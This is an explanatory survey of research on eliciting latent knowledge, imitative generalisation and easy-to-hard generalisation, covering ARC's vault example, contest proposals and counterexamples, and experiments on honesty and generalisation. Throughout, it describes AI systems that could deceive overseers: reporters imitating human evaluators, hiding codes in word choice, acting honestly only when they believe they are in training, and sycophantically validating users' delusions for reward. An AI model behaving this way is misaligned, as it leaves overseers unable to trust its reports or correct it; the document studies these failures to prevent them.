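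ARC set label errors aside for most of its report because it saw several ways to reduce them. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that some alternative is better. They could also train an AI critic to point out how a person might be wrong, and recheck any labels that turn out to have an unusually large effect on the reporter. The error rate that training can tolerate depends on how much data the reporter needs. If 10,000 examples are enough, Christiano and colleagues thought training could tolerate any rate well below 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100 in the example above. They considered the tie between the two reporters a more fundamental obstacle, because it remains even when every label is correct.

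### Fixes and counterexamples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) treated the search for a solution as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible situation where the method would produce a bad reporter. In early 2022 ARC invited the public to play. According to its *ELK prize results* (2022), it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. To win a prize, a proposal only had to survive the counterexamples that ARC had already published; it didn't have to solve the problem.

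Better labels may not rule out a reporter that imitates a human viewer. A person could operate the vault, secretly tamper with the camera, and then supply the correct label. A reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer would get these cases wrong, but it could learn to imitate a much more careful viewer who checks for every trick a human operator might think of. It would then get these cases right but still miss an attack based on physics that no human understands.

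AI assistants could teach people more tricks, but a reporter could imitate people who have had that help. ARC also doubted that assistants could keep up on a similar computing budget, because explaining something to people may cost far more than predicting it. For example, a model that explains why a protein folds as it does may be much more expensive to train than one that only predicts the shape. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announced the contest, therefore told entrants that better data would probably not be enough. They would probably need a penalty that depends on a model's internal structure and not only on its answers:

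$$\text{total}(r) = \text{loss}(r) + \lambda\, C(r)$$

Here r is a reporter, C(r) measures some feature that human simulators should have more of, and λ sets the weight of that feature. With perfect labels the two reporters have the same loss, so training favours the one with the lower C.

**Penalising complexity.** When the predictor's concepts are few and close to human ones, a direct translator's dictionary between the two should be shorter than the complete model of human reasoning that a human simulator needs. The dictionary grows as the predictor's concepts become more numerous and more foreign, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Beyond some point the human simulator is simpler, and the penalty favours it.

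**Penalising computation** might favour the direct translator, because it can look up what the predictor has already computed, while a human simulator must reason from the video to a conclusion. In the counterexample, the predictor's net has 10 trillion variables and almost any answer depends on a large share of them. Reading them all could take longer than simulating a person who watches a video. ARC found this counterexample less conclusive than the others, because some questions would also be very hard for a simulated person to work out. ARC left open the possibility that a well-chosen set of such questions might make honest answers require less computation than simulated ones.

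Training could require a reporter's answers to be consistent across scenarios. Suppose two scenarios involve nearly identical actions, but the tampering is visible in only one. A human simulator would report tampering only there, which may make people who compare the answers suspicious. But a reporter could learn to give whatever set of answers passes every check people can apply. ARC suspected that such a set always exists, since otherwise the checks would be enough to establish the truth on their own. It was less sure that a reporter could find one with little computation, and described its argument as far from conclusive. Other researchers have looked for consistent answers inside models without using labels.

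**Rewarding varied answers.** A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the video is the same, whereas a direct translator's answer also depends on what happened off camera. Many entrants therefore proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter can earn this reward by using that state as a random seed to pick one of the situations a person would think compatible with the video, and then describing it. Its answers would vary without indicating whether the diamond is still there.

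A stronger version requires the variation to be useful. A second AI tries to reconstruct the predictor's internal state from the reporter's answers, and the reporter earns a reward when the second AI succeeds. A dishonest reporter could pass information to the second AI through its choice of words, or through arbitrary answers to questions on which people have no firm view. Entrants who blocked the simplest of these codes won prizes, because ARC could then defeat their proposals only by making the further pessimistic assumption that a reporter can easily hide a code in its choice among the plausible stories about what happened.

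**Extrapolating to better evaluators.** Another proposal was to collect labels from increasingly careful evaluators, tag each label with its source, and then ask the model what an even better evaluator would answer. ARC objected that a model might learn to predict the process that produced the labels, and then behave badly when given a tag that the process could never have produced.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tested a similar idea on a small scale. A language model saw one-digit sums with a user's proposed answer and had to say whether the answer was right. Each training prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was, and the model got more reward for agreeing with a wrong answer when the evaluator was more suggestible. The test prompts described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, which no training prompt had done. The model wrongly agreed in 21.6% of cases on average,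 compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions.

The average combines two different outcomes. In six of the nine training runs the model learned to follow the descriptions, and in the other three it remained sycophantic. The task was also easier than ARC's. The less suggestible evaluators in training still rewarded a correct rejection more than a wrong agreement, so the model had already received rewards for telling the truth. It is also much easier to describe an evaluator who can't be fooled about one-digit sums than one who can't be fooled by a superhuman security system.

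### When the concepts don't match

Several of these counterexamples rely on the translation being long and laborious, which it might be if the predictor's concepts don't match human ones. ARC calls this difference in concepts ontology mismatch, and its worked example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead.

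People living in such a world who saw only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block would come to think in terms of objects, such as a small one that drifts diagonally and another that flickers between two sizes. The predictor instead tracks individual cells. To say whether an object is present, a direct translator must know which pattern of cells people mean. That is easy for the small drifting object, which has only five live cells. For an object of a million cells, the translator must contain the whole pattern, while a human simulator needs only the rules by which people recognise the object and expect it to move. As objects get bigger, the translator's description grows in proportion to the number of cells, and the simulator's grows more slowly.

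ARC didn't expect real models to differ from people in such a tidy way. It worried more about models whose internal workings don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise. In 2021 it thought language models might reason mostly in human concepts, or might reason partly in ways that have no short explanation.

The correct answer can also be unclear when an AI model's concepts differ from people's. Suppose people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, but the model has learned that a virus causes it. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and somebody asks the model whether there was miasma in the room. ARC's intuition is that the model should answer yes if the guests had flu, because people use the word for whatever really causes such outbreaks. If the guests had been poisoned, it should answer no, even though the pattern of illness looks the same.

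ARC considered such cases a problem for philosophy and didn't count them against a training method. Friedl and colleagues also exclude them by assuming that the agent and its developers share a set of variables. The diamond is a convenient example because the owners' concept of it is sound and they are wrong only about where it is. The owners' problem would remain even if every disputed concept had an agreed translation.

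### How much a possible failure proves

A counterexample in ARC's game only has to be possible, not likely. Christiano and colleagues gave two reasons for this strict rule. A method that works on AI of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to develop another. Testing ideas on paper against simple imagined cases is also quicker than building and training each one. Because the counterexamples needn't be likely, they can't be used to estimate how often real training would go wrong. The report shows that correct labels don't guarantee correct generalisation, not that models will generalise incorrectly.

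But honest reporting may be easier to learn, which ARC found plausible at first sight. The predictor has to represent the situation anyway, and the most natural way to answer questions may be to translate that representation into words. Language models also learn from human writing, which could keep the translation short. The Game of Life example shows that a translation can become very long, but not that it does so in models people train. Researchers have since tested which reporter training produces by planting systematic errors in the data.

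A more ambitious version of the reply is that a model which starts out honest will stay honest, because small updates are enough to preserve honesty and switching to dishonesty would take a big one. Some contest entrants therefore proposed training a series of reporters for gradually more powerful predictors and penalising only the change from each reporter to the next. Alignment Research Center answered that a predictor might acquire an entirely new way of predicting, with no intermediate stages. The next reporter would then need a second translation, and a human simulator for the new part could be a smaller addition than an honest translator. In that case, the reporter would be honest about some things and not others, depending on how the predictor stores them, so a long record of honest answers would be poor evidence that the next one is honest.

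Some optimists accepted that the problem might arise for superintelligent systems, but hoped to use only weaker ones, with methods that break work into pieces people can judge. Those weaker systems could then help find a solution. In 2021, Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

### From reporters to explanations

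By the end of 2022, the Alignment Research Center had changed its approach. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) uses the same vault but outlines a new method. Researchers take scenarios in which they are confident that the diamond stayed put, and look for an explanation of how the predictor's computation leads it to predict a diamond on camera. When it predicts a diamond for a new plan, they check whether the same explanation accounts for that prediction. If a different computation produced it, that is a sign of tampering.

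A warning of this kind shows only that something is unusual. The owners can reject a plan on that basis, but they can't learn what happened. So the method would help more with safety than with the open-ended questions that a reporter was meant to answer, although the absence of a warning would be good evidence that the diamond is really there.

The Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024) still lists eliciting latent knowledge as one of two central problems, alongside keeping AI systems aligned on unfamiliar inputs. ARC was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in its 2021 report. It hoped to address both problems with "heuristic explanations", mathematical accounts of a network's behaviour that a computer can search for and that are less strict than proofs. In early tests on small language models, a method inspired by this idea estimated the probability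 of rare outputs better than plain sampling did, but no better than searching for inputs that trigger them. One critic replied that ARC had based its whole plan on heuristic explanations without results to justify it.

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026, and in *Returning to ARC* he wrote that "we have only very crude tools to control how models generalize". He estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman. In an interview published that November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

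His plan is to explain mechanically why a model performs well in training, use the explanation to predict what it will do elsewhere, and train against those predictions. For instance, an explanation might show that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Training could then distinguish the two reporters, because developers could penalise a wrong answer in a situation they can't stage. The plan requires that explaining a network's behaviour isn't much harder than producing it by training, which Christiano thought was less likely than not. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

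Even full success would leave part of the vault problem unsolved. In the comments, Christiano explained that such a method could estimate the chance that something would look badly wrong if people investigated an incident. That would expose a theft that a thorough search of the vault would uncover, but not one hidden so well that no investigation would ever find it. To ask about the hidden theft, people would have to specify a question about what causes their observations, not just about the observations themselves. Christiano wrote that the philosophical work needed for this still had to be done.

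## Letting human judgement choose how a model generalises

In the vault example, an honest reporter and a human simulator fit the training labels equally well, so the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. An earlier proposal, *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020), would let people make that kind of choice. They would choose the explanation of the training data that makes most sense to them, and the network would only imitate how they apply it. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Beth Barnes, 2021) describes a simplified version, based on work with Christiano at OpenAI.

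### From a hired forecaster to a background text

Suppose a planner has a set D of past forecasting questions with known outcomes, and a set D′ of questions about the coming years. The usual approach is to train a network on D and apply it to D′. How the network extrapolates then depends on its inductive bias, and Christiano thought its answers would be far from what a sensible person would conclude from the same data.

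If both sets were small, the planner wouldn't need machine learning, because someone could study D and use what they learned to answer the questions in D′. If only D′ were large, that person could answer a random sample of its questions, and a network trained to imitate those answers could supply the rest. The person would generalise from past to future, and the network would only have to generalise from a random sample to the set it came from.

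The difficult case is when D has billions of examples, too many for anyone to study. Christiano proposes searching for a background text z that contains the lessons of D. For forecasting, z might describe a few ways to extrapolate trends, some assumptions about the world and estimates of important quantities. The procedure has four steps.

1. People judge how plausible a candidate z is by itself.
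2. People assume that z is true and judge how likely each label in D is, one example at a time.
3. A search finds the text with the best combined score:

$$z^* = \arg\max_{z}\Big[\log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\log P_H(y \mid x, z)\Big]$$

4. People who have z\* answer a random sample of D′. A network learns to imitate their answers and answers the rest.

P_H(z) is the human prior, the probability people assign to z before they see the data. P_H(y | x, z) is the probability they would assign to label y for input x if they accepted z. A search needs far more of these judgements than people could make, so networks learn to imitate them. People keep judging new candidates during the search so that the networks don't have to score texts unlike those they were trained on. The score is Bayes' rule in logarithms, so the highest-scoring text is the one people would find most probable if they could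 update on all of D.

This test is stricter than the one Flint's astronomers had for their explanations, because a text scores well only if people can use it to make predictions. In the case of the planets, z might be the law of gravity.

### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the method with a set of dog photographs in which every husky stands on snow. The labellers know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart, and in the new photographs some huskies stand on grass. Snow behind huskies was already a familiar problem. In the AXRP podcast interview *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), the AI researcher Peter Hase recalls the excitement around 2015 over methods that highlight the parts of an image a vision model uses, such as the snow.

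Suppose D has 1,000 photographs, with all the other breeds on grass, and the search is comparing two texts. One describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. The other says that a photograph shows a husky if its lower half is mostly white. With either text, people give the correct label a probability of 0.95 on every photograph, so both have a log likelihood of 1,000 × ln 0.95, or about −51.3. An ordinary network has no particular reason to prefer the first rule. But people know that breed names refer to animals and not to the ground under them. If they give the first text a prior of 1 in 100 and the second a prior of 1 in a million, the totals are

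$$\text{wolf-like dog: } -4.6 - 51.3 = -55.9 \qquad\qquad \text{white pixels: } -13.8 - 51.3 = -65.1$$

and the first text wins. Given a husky on grass, a network that learned the snow rule names some other breed, and it calls a greyhound on snow a husky. Someone with the winning text can get both right, and so can a network that imitates that person.

The prior counts only once, however, while the likelihood counts once for every photograph. If the snow rule were slightly easier to apply, so that people gave the correct labels a probability of 0.96, its total would rise to −54.6 and it would win. The search would then need to find a better text, perhaps one that describes the wolf-like dog and adds that the huskies in this collection happen to be on snow. That text would fit D just as well, and its readers would know not to rely on snow elsewhere.

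Barnes concedes that nobody needs this method to label photographs of dogs, because labellers could use a breed guide or study the photographs themselves. The method is meant for data whose patterns are too complicated for people to learn from a few examples.

### Correct on average

Even if people choose the right text, the final network may not always imitate them. Training on a random sample of D′ controls only how good its answers are on average. Suppose people answer 10,000 questions, the network answers another 100,000, and it gives a disastrous answer to one question in 100,000 at random. The chance of at least one disastrous answer is about 10% during training and 63% afterwards. When a reader raised a case like this, Christiano agreed that preventing such rare failures would take other methods. He aimed to get the average right first, because otherwise developers wouldn't know which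 answers were good.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022) adds that a network might learn to tell when its developers can no longer modify it, and then behave differently. Imitative generalisation therefore has the opposite weakness to agents that ask for help. It is designed to answer unfamiliar questions correctly, but doesn't rule out a catastrophe.

### A text too large to judge

People given a few pages of background wouldn't forecast as well as someone who had practised on D for years, and a network trained directly on D might do better still. To compete, z would have to contain much more. Christiano imagined a whole library, with AI systems that help people use it by breaking questions into smaller ones or by debating what the library implies. Searching for such a text could be much harder than training an ordinary network, because text can't be improved by the small numerical adjustments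 that work for a network's parameters. Christiano therefore suggested having people propose candidates and training a model to imitate how they search.

Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Barnes asks what instructions would let a blind person classify photographs. The instructions would be extremely long and would have to explain how to calculate the edges of objects pixel by pixel. It's even less clear what text would let anyone predict how a protein folds.

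Barnes's alternative is to make z a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". A blind labeller could then use the network to check the ears, coat and tail. But a note might be false, and a snow detector mislabelled as a husky detector would fit D just as well as a real husky detector. People would have to look at the network's structure, see that snow alone activates the detector, and give the note a low prior.

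That requires people to understand the network in detail, which is already the goal of interpretability research. Barnes saw the proposal converging with "microscope AI", in which people study a trained network to find out what it has learned but never use it directly. About a year after his original post, Christiano had also come to think that z would have to reflect the structure of the network it was meant to replace.

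According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, judging a large z is harder than using it. To classify one dog, a person needs only the parts of z about similar dogs, which an AI assistant could find. To judge how plausible z is, people must consider all of it, although they can only look at a little at a time.

### Adding up the uncertainty

Judging z one statement at a time doesn't work either, because the score requires the probability that everything in z is true, which depends on how the statements are related (Irving, Shah and Hubinger, 2022, *Learning the smooth prior*). Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, gives the example of four rewordings of the husky description, each with a probability of 0.9. The probability that all four are true is also about 0.9, because they are true or false together. Adding the unrelated statement that tomatoes are usually red, also at 0.9, lowers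 it to about 0.8.

The difference becomes large in a long text. If 1,000 statements each have a probability of 0.99, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.00004 if they are independent and about 0.99 if they are rewordings of one statement. On the logarithmic scale of the score, these figures differ by 10, which is more than the 9.2 that separated the two husky texts when they fitted the data equally well. People could choose the wrong text simply because they misjudged which statements were independent.

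Sorting the statements into independent groups wouldn't solve this, because a text generator can produce a chain of sentences that changes gradually from huskies to tomatoes. Each sentence is closely related to its neighbours but not to distant ones, so there is no natural place to divide the chain.

Irving hoped that people could work out the probability of the whole text from the probabilities of small groups of statements. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show that this can't be literally true. Suppose three statements say that the roll is "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4". Any two of them are both true with probability 1/4, and so are all three. If the third statement is instead "2 or 3", any two are still both true with probability 1/4, but all three can never be true at once. A dishonest AI assistant could mislead people about the whole text by quoting the probabilities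 for pairs.

Rohin Shah expected a sufficiently intelligent system to eventually find arguments that exploit such gaps. Irving replied that a safety margin might be enough, and compared this to numerically stable calculations, where no inputs can push the rounding error past a known limit. To set the margin, researchers would first have to understand how the assumption fails. Neither of them knew what a debate about the probability of a large z would look like, or whether people could judge it.

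If people could judge the whole of z, they could also catch contradictions between answers given at different times. Irving borrows an example from the economist Tyler Cowen. Suppose economic stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage only if supply responds weakly. An AI adviser could recommend both policies in separate conversations, and each recommendation might look reasonable. A check on z as a whole would search for such conflicts and lower the score of any text containing them.

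### When the human prior is wrong

People are often bad at judging which claims are plausible, which is part of why they need science. The formula allows for this to some extent, since enough evidence in D outweighs a low prior. Defenders of the proposal add that people with good AI assistance could adopt a network's prior whenever they thought it better than their own. But they might not recognise a better prior, and D can't correct a bad one if it contains no evidence relevant to the question.

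Suppose doctors in the 1970s had applied the method to a large set of stomach ulcer records that covered diet, stress and symptoms but included no tests for bacteria. Two texts fit the records equally well, one with stress as the cause and the other with an infection. Most doctors at the time would have given the infection a very low prior, so the method would have selected the text about stress, although bacteria turned out to cause many ulcers. The final network would then have given the same wrong answer as a well-read doctor of the time. The method succeeds in the husky example because people already know how breed names work. When people cannot check the answer and the data leave several answers open, the result is only as reliable as the human prior.

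### Later experiments

Christiano was at first very excited about the proposal, which he thought might solve the problem of inaccessible information. In 2021 Barnes said on AXRP that none of the versions they had in mind seemed likely to work, though some completely impractical ones would do roughly the right thing (quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior*). No published experiment appears to have tested the full procedure. In June 2026 a commenter who still thought it promising in theory knew of no empirical work on it.

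Researchers have tried parts of imitative generalisation for other purposes. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) used human judgements to train a prior over hypotheses written in ordinary language. But it translated each hypothesis into computer code to calculate how well it fitted the data, whereas imitative generalisation has people judge the fit.

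The commenter was responding to a more closely related paper, *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* by Biddulph and colleagues (2026). In their experiments, one language model follows written instructions on many examples and receives a reward. A second model reads the results and rewrites the instructions, and the cycle repeats. Everything the system learns is in the instructions, because neither model's parameters change.

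In one of their three settings, the reward favoured agreeing with users' delusions if the users trusted AI advice, but not if they were sceptical of it. The optimised instructions told the model to check how a user usually treated advice, and to "validate" or "debunk" the belief accordingly. Models trained on the same reward with ordinary reinforcement learning, which changes the parameters, very rarely mentioned this distinction in their reasoning.

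Biddulph and colleagues then had a language model delete the objectionable instructions. The reward used in training generally fell, but performance on what the researchers actually wanted rose. Deleting instructions this way resembles applying a crude human prior once, after the search, instead of using it to guide the search. The researchers also knew what good behaviour looked like in each setting, so the experiment doesn't test the method on questions humans cannot check.

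In two of the three settings, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, which fits Christiano's worry that searching over texts might be harder than training a network. Deleting the bad instructions didn't always remove their effect. In one case, the remaining instructions to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "RFID" were enough to make the model tend to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Someone reading those instructions could easily take them for advice about style. In imitative generalisation, people would decide what a text implies, so a hint that affects only language models should not change the answers, provided the models that imitate those people also ignore it.

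## Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

If people can label easy questions reliably but not hard ones, developers can train a model on the easy ones and hope it still gives true answers to the hard ones. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalisation. They test it on hard questions whose answers they know but leave out of training. Several experiments have found that skill carries over fairly well. Fewer have tested whether honesty also carries over, and a model could work out the right answer without reporting it.

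### A model that reads French

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), Christiano imagined a language model that has learned to predict both English and French text but has seen few translations. Its developers want it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They can check its answers about grammar against a textbook and those about literal meanings against a dictionary, but they can't judge tone, such as whether a speaker sounds angry or sad. So they train the model to answer questions about grammar and definitions, then ask it about tone.

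The model must already have learned something about tone, because tone affects which words come next. Christiano used a grid to show what training selects for (marked ✓) and what it leaves open.

| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives plausible answers | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Gives accurate answers | ✓ | ✓ | ? |

In real use nobody could fill in the last cell, but in an experiment bilingual speakers could mark the answers about tone. Researchers could then compare the model with one that had also trained on tone. A commenter warned that the comparison might be hard to interpret. Suppose the model gives coherent but wrong answers 10% of the time with training on tone and 17% without it. The gap might mean that the answers of the model trained without tone don't reflect what it has learned, or only that the extra training taught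 the other model more about tone. Christiano said he would tentatively count this as a negative result, and would want to know whether the gap shrank as models grew.

Machine learning usually works best with many varied examples, but Christiano wanted only three to five categories. He divided real questions into those people can answer quickly, those they can answer with careful thought, those where careful people make mistakes that a thorough analysis can catch, and those people never get right. Developers could collect millions of questions from the first three groups, but the model would still have only three groups from which to learn what stays the same from one group to the next.

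Christiano guessed that training on grammar and definitions alone would not produce accurate answers about tone. He was more hopeful about also rewarding plausible answers about tone, which is the middle row of the grid. A model asked whether an author is angry or sad might reply that *en colère* means "angry". A developer who speaks no French can see that this doesn't answer the question. A model penalised for such replies could learn either to tell the truth about tone or to make up convincing answers. Since it has to tell the truth about grammar and definitions anyway, telling the truth about everything might be the easiest policy to learn.

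Another commenter expected this training to make the answers much more plausible but only somewhat more correct, so the remaining errors would be harder to spot. Complete honesty would fit the training, but so would many coherent policies that are often wrong. Christiano replied that developers could keep adding consistency checks, and that a model would need to understand what people mean by "tone" to pass them all. The commenter put the chance of a negative result above 80%, while Christiano put the chance of a strong positive result at perhaps 50%. The commenter was right about the reward, because a judge who knows no French gives a true answer and an equally plausible false one the same score. Whether the model learns to tell the truth then depends on its inductive bias, as it did with the two reporters in the vault.

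Christiano mainly worried that the experiment might be too easy. People often write honest explanations of French sentences, so a language model's training data contains many of them, but it contains no explanations of things that no human understands. He thought a better test might be to have a model play the video game StarCraft and explain what is happening, without training it on any text about the game.

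### Harder puzzles and a hundred dollars

Later experiments kept the idea of withheld answers but used other tasks. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, trained reward models, which choose the better of two responses to an instruction. They trained each model on one set of tasks and tested it on another, using 69 such pairs. To separate a failure to use knowledge from simple ignorance, they measured what they called elicitation:

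$$\text{elicitation} = \frac{\text{accuracy on the new tasks after training on the old ones}}{\text{accuracy after training on the new tasks directly}}$$

The language model LLaMA-30B, trained to judge answers to Python programming problems, chose the right answer to 84% of questions about US history. Its elicitation was 87%, which implies that direct training on history would have brought it to about 97%. After training on easy Raven puzzles, in which the solver picks the shape that completes a pattern, the same model scored 75% on hard ones. The paper describes the 75% as accuracy in one place and as elicitation in another. Either would be a modest result, because guessing between two responses gets 50% accuracy.

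Other pairs tested whether the model had learned to judge obedience and truth, or only something that usually goes with them. One instruction asks for the name of an animal that barks and says not to answer in capitals, even though doing so would earn $100. After training on ordinary instructions and exam questions, LLaMA-30B often preferred the disobedient answer to such instructions. It also favoured accurate answers when the instruction asked for a wrong one, and favoured common misconceptions over the truth. Elicitation averaged 85% across tasks that were only harder or unfamiliar, but 53% across these tests. The model rarely failed because it lacked the knowledge, since direct training brought accuracy close to 100% on most tasks, though that training may also have taught it something new.

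Clymer and colleagues then compared the trained model with a crude rule that picks the response to which the untrained model assigns a higher probability as text. The trained model's choices matched this rule more often (70% of test examples) than they matched the correct answer (66%). Further analysis suggested that the model had not learned exactly this rule. It may instead have learned to favour an agreeable, human-like character, because such characters are common in internet text and the model therefore represents them more strongly. The evidence for this explanation is weak, but other researchers have since taken up the concern, including Canavan and colleagues in their 2026 stress tests.

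Larger models did better on the harder and unfamiliar tasks but, on average, no better on the probing ones. Reading the answer from a model's internal activations helped a little. On the 15 most difficult pairs, the best such method improved elicitation over the untrained model by 12 percentage points, out of a possible gain of about 48. Ordinary fine-tuning improved it by 4. On 6 of the 15 pairs, the best activation-based method did about as well as guessing, or worse.

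Clymer and colleagues point out that a model could do well on every GENIES task by imitating human judgement. A method that passed all 69 tests might therefore still fail on questions where human judgement is wrong, although failures on the tests are informative.

### Easy labels and hard exams

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, reported much better results on ordinary exam questions. They worked mainly with Llama-2-70b, giving it about ten easy examples in a prompt or training it on 160. They then tested it on hard questions about school science, college science, general knowledge and arithmetic. Their measure was the share of the benefit of hard training data that easy data also provides:

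$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

Each term is a model's accuracy on the hard questions after training on easy data, after training on hard data, or with no training. If a model scores 50% with no training, 60% with hard data and 58% with easy data, the easy data has recovered 80% of the gap between the first two scores. In most of the experiments, the figure was between 70% and 100%. It fell as the difference in difficulty between the training and test questions grew. When the test questions were college science, training on US eighth-grade questions recovered 74% of the gap and training on third-grade questions recovered 57%.

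Easy data can even be better than hard data, because people label it more accurately. When the researchers simulated labelling errors of 10% in the easy data and 20% in the hard data, training on the easy data worked at least as well on hard questions. When evaluators make predictable mistakes at a steady rate, training favours a reporter that imitates them, so avoiding questions they often get wrong helps with honesty as well as accuracy.

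Ten examples of school science can't teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues concluded that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has, perhaps by prompting it to use an internal representation of truth. They found that trivially simple examples in the same format gave different results, so the format was not the whole explanation. But the examples might equally have prompted the model to give whatever answer an exam board would mark as correct, which on these questions is also the true answer. The researchers also couldn't rule out that the models had seen the test questions before.

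### Judging harder solutions

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, trained models to judge hard answers as well as to produce them. They sorted competition mathematics problems into five difficulty levels and trained a generator and an evaluator only on levels 1 to 3. The evaluator learned from labels that marked each step of a solution as right or wrong. The generator then wrote many solutions to each test problem, and the evaluator scored them. The best method adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If three solutions give 12 with scores of 0.2 each and one gives 15 with a score of 0.9, the system answers 15.

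With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model answered 52.5% of the 500 test problems correctly. Using the scores to choose answers beat a simple majority vote by a wider margin on hard problems than on easy ones, which suggests the ability to judge solutions transferred better than the ability to write them.

Sun and colleagues also used an evaluator to train a smaller generator by reinforcement learning. The generator's accuracy rose from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above the previous best result of 33.0%, which had used labels from every level. Nearly all of the improvement came from easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On the hard problems, levels 4 and 5, it rose from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more problems out of roughly 260. They also decided when to stop training by measuring accuracy on a validation set that included hard problems with known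 answers, which nobody could do for questions humans cannot check.

The method assumes that evaluating is easier than generating. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult open-ended mathematics, three models checked their own solutions step by step. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right.

That is a modest achievement, since a checker that approved every step would match the second figure exactly, but it does mean the models caught some of their own errors. But on some tasks, according to *When Does Verification Pay Off* (2025), verifying an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as finding it. The paper cites earlier evidence that models can improve by checking their own work on Sudoku but not on factual recall. An evaluator trained on easy questions would therefore help least on hard questions that depend on facts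 it lacks.

### Hard for people or hard for models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, disputed the optimistic results. They argued that earlier studies had relied too much on human ideas of difficulty, such as school grade or the length of a question. They instead used the results of thousands of language models on six datasets and a formula from educational testing:

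$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Kordi and colleagues estimated both from the results, sorted each dataset into ten groups by difficulty, and trained seven models on one group at a time. Training carried over best to neighbouring groups and less well as the gap in difficulty widened. When the gap was wide, training sometimes made a model worse. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that models trained mostly on easy examples struggle with harder ones.

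The new difficulty scores were only weakly related to most human measures of difficulty. Many questions that are hard for people may therefore be easy for models, in which case the gap in difficulty that Hase and colleagues tested was smaller for models than it looked. But human difficulty determines which questions people can label, so splitting questions by human difficulty is closer to the problem of questions people can't check. The results of Kordi and colleagues matter most if those questions are also much harder for the model.

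### Skill and honesty

GENIES gave such different results because its probing tasks measured something other than what the mathematics and science exams measure, not because of these disagreements about difficulty. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes dishonesty, which is stating something the model assesses to be false, from incompetence, which is stating something false that it assesses to be true. The exams mostly test competence. The truth, the answer key and an educated person's opinion nearly always match on exam questions, so a high score doesn't show which of them the model has learned to report. The three differ in the GENIES probing tasks. A model could transfer its skill from school physics to college physics and still choose a popular misconception over the truth.

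Some benchmarks measure honesty separately from accuracy. In MASK, which Anthropic has used in its research, testers ask a question in a neutral setting and treat the answer as the model's belief. They then put the model under pressure, for instance by making it responsible for somebody's public image, and check whether it contradicts its earlier answer. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also compares statements with beliefs. It found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was accurate 86.46% of the time but had an honesty score of 68.99%. Larger open models tended to be more accurate, but not consistently more honest.

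Such tests can catch a model that changes its answer under pressure, but they miss a human simulator that gives, in both settings, the answer its evaluators expect, because it never contradicts itself.

Easy questions may also be poor training for honesty. If a model already answers them truthfully, for example by saying that Paris is in France, the training has no dishonest behaviour to correct.

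### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

More recently, in *Where and What to Reward*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied whether training on tasks that a program can mark also helps on tasks that it can't. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts at a time. In some runs a program rewarded correct final answers. In others a reward model, trained on human preferences, scored the whole response without seeing the correct answer. The scores below are percentages.

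| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, marked by a program | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, scored by a reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Conversation, scored by a reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The mathematics test uses the same 500 problems that Sun and colleagues used. Before any of this training, a model about an eighth the size of their largest scored 71.6%, compared with their 52.5%.

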